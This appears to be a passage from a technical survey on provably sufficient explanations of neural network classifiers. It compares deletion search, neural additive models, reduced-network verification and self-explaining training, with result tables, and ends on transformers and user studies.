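The majority vote of 21 inputs, all on, shows how large the difference can be. Deletion removes the first ten inputs, keeps the other eleven and stops after 21 calls. To confirm that eleven is the smallest size, an algorithm that learns only from counterexamples must rule out every set of ten inputs. Each counterexample switches off at least eleven inputs and leaves at most ten on, so it rules out at most one set of ten. The algorithm therefore needs 352,716 counterexamples, one for each set.

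Many functions require fewer counterexamples. In the example with 20 pairs, 20 counterexamples, one for each pair, prove that no reason has fewer than 20 features. The hitting-set search works well on functions like this and badly on functions like the majority vote, and we usually don't know in advance which kind a network resembles.

### Networks that add up one feature at a time

A neural additive model avoids this search by design. It gives each feature its own small network and adds up their outputs:

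f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The class is 1 if the total is at least 0. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan and colleagues use this structure to find smallest distance-restricted explanations. For each feature, a verifier computes how far that feature alone can lower the total within ε. These drops add up, so it is best to free the features with the smallest drops first.

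Suppose the total is 4 and four features can lower it by 1, 2, 3.5 and 5. Freeing the first two lowers it by 3, which is safe, but freeing the third as well would lower it by 6.5. So the smallest explanation is the third and fourth features. If the deletion algorithm tested the third feature first, it would free that one and have to keep the other three, giving an explanation that is subset-minimal but not smallest.

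The verifier only has to bound the drops tightly enough to rank them, and it can calculate these bounds for all features in parallel on very small networks. A binary search then finds how many features to free, and the number of calls to the full model grows only logarithmically with the number of features. The table compares this method with the deletion algorithm, run in either an arbitrary order or one that tests the least sensitive features first. Each cell gives the average number of features and the average time.

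| Method | Breast cancer | Credit | Home-equity loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking and binary search | 4.0; 36 s | 3.8; 133 s | 5.6; 318 s |
| Deletion, arbitrary order | 16.6; 635 s | 12.4; 474 s | 15.6; 146 s |
| Deletion, least sensitive first | 16.3; 637 s | 3.8; 408 s | 9.5; 250 s |

The new method was slower than both versions of deletion on the home-equity data, although the paper describes it as faster in general. This may be because ranking takes longer when two features have nearly equal drops. The explanations are short enough to read on all three datasets. The proof matters even for such simple models. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the method took 5 to 7 seconds, but only 31% of the credit explanations and 25% of the home-equity ones were sufficient.

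The paper cites earlier work that found additive models competitive on tabular data, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing one. Additive models cannot represent some simple functions, such as the two-pair function. This function outputs 1 when only a1 and a2 are on, and when only b1 and b2 are on, so an additive model's total would have to be at least 0 in both cases. It outputs 0 when only a1 and b1 are on, and when only a2 and b2 are on, so both of those totals would have to be below 0. This is impossible because the first two totals of an additive model have the same sum as the last two. Additive models are easy to explain partly because they cannot learn that two features substitute for each other.

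### Proving with a smaller network

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* keeps the original network, and therefore its accuracy, but does most of the proof on a smaller copy. The method merges hidden units that behave alike throughout the region under test. Suppose two units output between 0.9 and 1 everywhere in that region, and a unit in the next layer multiplies their outputs by 2 and 3. Together they contribute between 4.5 and 5, so we can delete them and add that interval to the next unit's constant.

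The reduced network outputs a range for each class instead of a single score. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class, the explanation is also sufficient for the original network. If the ranges overlap, the program looks for a counterexample and runs it through the original network. If the counterexample holds there too, the feature must stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the program restores some of the merged units and tries again. It starts with 10% of the units and adds 10% at a time. If it runs to completion, it returns the same explanation as ordinary deletion.

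| | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, ordinary deletion | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Time, reduced networks | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Time limit for the size comparison | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Pixels at the limit, ordinary deletion | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Pixels at the limit, reduced networks | 204 | 308 | 231 |

A saving of 36% to 56% is useful, but explaining a traffic sign still takes almost three hours. The guarantees are also very narrow. For CIFAR-10, ε was only 0.001 because the network was not very robust. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ordinary image file stores it in steps of about 0.004, so the guaranteed region contains no other image that such a file could store.

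### Networks trained to give their own reasons

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* trains a network to produce a reason along with each prediction. The network has an extra output between 0 and 1 for every input feature, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the reason. During training, each input passes through the network twice. On the second pass, the features in the reason keep their values, while the others can take a fixed value, random values, or the values that an adversarial attack finds most likely to change the class. The training loss penalizes wrong predictions, a different class on the second pass, and long reasons.

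The next table gives the results for training with attacks, where ε is 0.12. "Held up" means the class stayed the same when an attack changed the features outside the reason.

| Data | Share of input in the reason | Held up | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7% |

Producing a reason takes less than a thousandth of a second, but each training step requires about twice the usual computation, or more if attacks are used. For digits, 1.4% of the image is about 11 pixels, far fewer than in any strict explanation in the experiments above.

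But nobody has proved that these reasons are sufficient, and an attack can miss a counterexample. Two measurements of Anchors suggest how much this could matter. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, its explanations of digits held up against attacks 97.5% of the time. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, a verifier confirmed only 25% of its explanations as sufficient, even though ε was 0.01 instead of 0.12. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the networks were different and a verifier can fail to confirm a valid reason. Still, it would be unwise to read 99.3% as the share of reasons that a verifier would accept. Checking a proposed reason takes one verifier call, whereas finding one by deletion takes a call for each feature, so a natural next step would be to check the proposed reasons wherever a verifier can handle the network.

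### Language models and the largest proofs

The same training also works on BERT, a transformer language model from 2018. On film reviews, the reasons contained 29% of the text when a blank marker replaced the other words and 50% when random words did. In tests, which again are not proofs, the reasons preserved the prediction in 98% and 96% of cases respectively, and accuracy fell by less than 1%.

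Proofs are harder for language models for two reasons. The distance limits that work for pixels don't suit words, because a word can't be changed by 1%. If ten words are free to vary and each could be any of 30,000, a proof must cover about 6 × 10^44 texts. Transformers also multiply computed values by one another, so the linear constraints and switches that describe a ReLU network are not enough to describe them.

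Work from 2026 has therefore aimed at narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check whether a circuit extracted from a transformer makes the same decisions as a simple reference program on every input in a stated set, whether each connection is necessary, and whether irrelevant changes to the input leave the result unchanged. When a circuit is too hard to encode, the solver checks a symbolic substitute. The paper expressly does not attempt to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

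*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proves that a transformer of the kind used in chatbots is equivalent to a network that reads its input one step at a time and keeps running totals. It then approximates this network with a weighted automaton, a machine that moves between finitely many states and assigns a number to each text. A test on the automaton gives formal guarantees for a restricted type of transformer. Neither approach is an abductive explanation of a language model's answer to a particular prompt.

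Which network is the largest with a proved explanation depends on how we measure size. The largest by ReLU units is probably the digit classifier that De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban explained, which has about 230,000, although the verifier could not show that the explanation was minimal. A strong candidate for the largest by weights is the CIFAR-10 network in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, which has about 4.2 million, calculated from its published layer sizes. *FAME* claims the first formal explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, but they are minimal only relative to its approximate bounds. For comparison, ResNet50 has about 25 million weights and the standard version of BERT about 110 million.

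### Whether people can use the result

Faster verifiers can remove pixels that stayed in an explanation only because time ran out, but the result may still be too long to read easily, because it cannot be shorter than the smallest set that guarantees the decision. If that set has 200 pixels, a shorter reason requires weakening the guarantee, describing the input differently or training another network. The additive models, with four to six features per explanation, are among the few neural networks whose strict reasons a person could understand at a glance.

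Some evidence suggests that sets of features help people more than importance scores do. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues cite three papers, from 2018 and 2022, in which sufficient or contrastive reasons improved people's predictions more than additive scores did. One of the three introduced Anchors, whose rules come from sampling. The sufficient regions that helped students in the study by Shitole and colleagues also came from a search without proofs. These studies support giving people a set of features, but they don't show that a proof makes the set more useful. To test that, researchers could give one group proved reasons and another group shorter, sampled ones, then ask both to predict the classifier's decisions on inputs where the sampled reasons fail.
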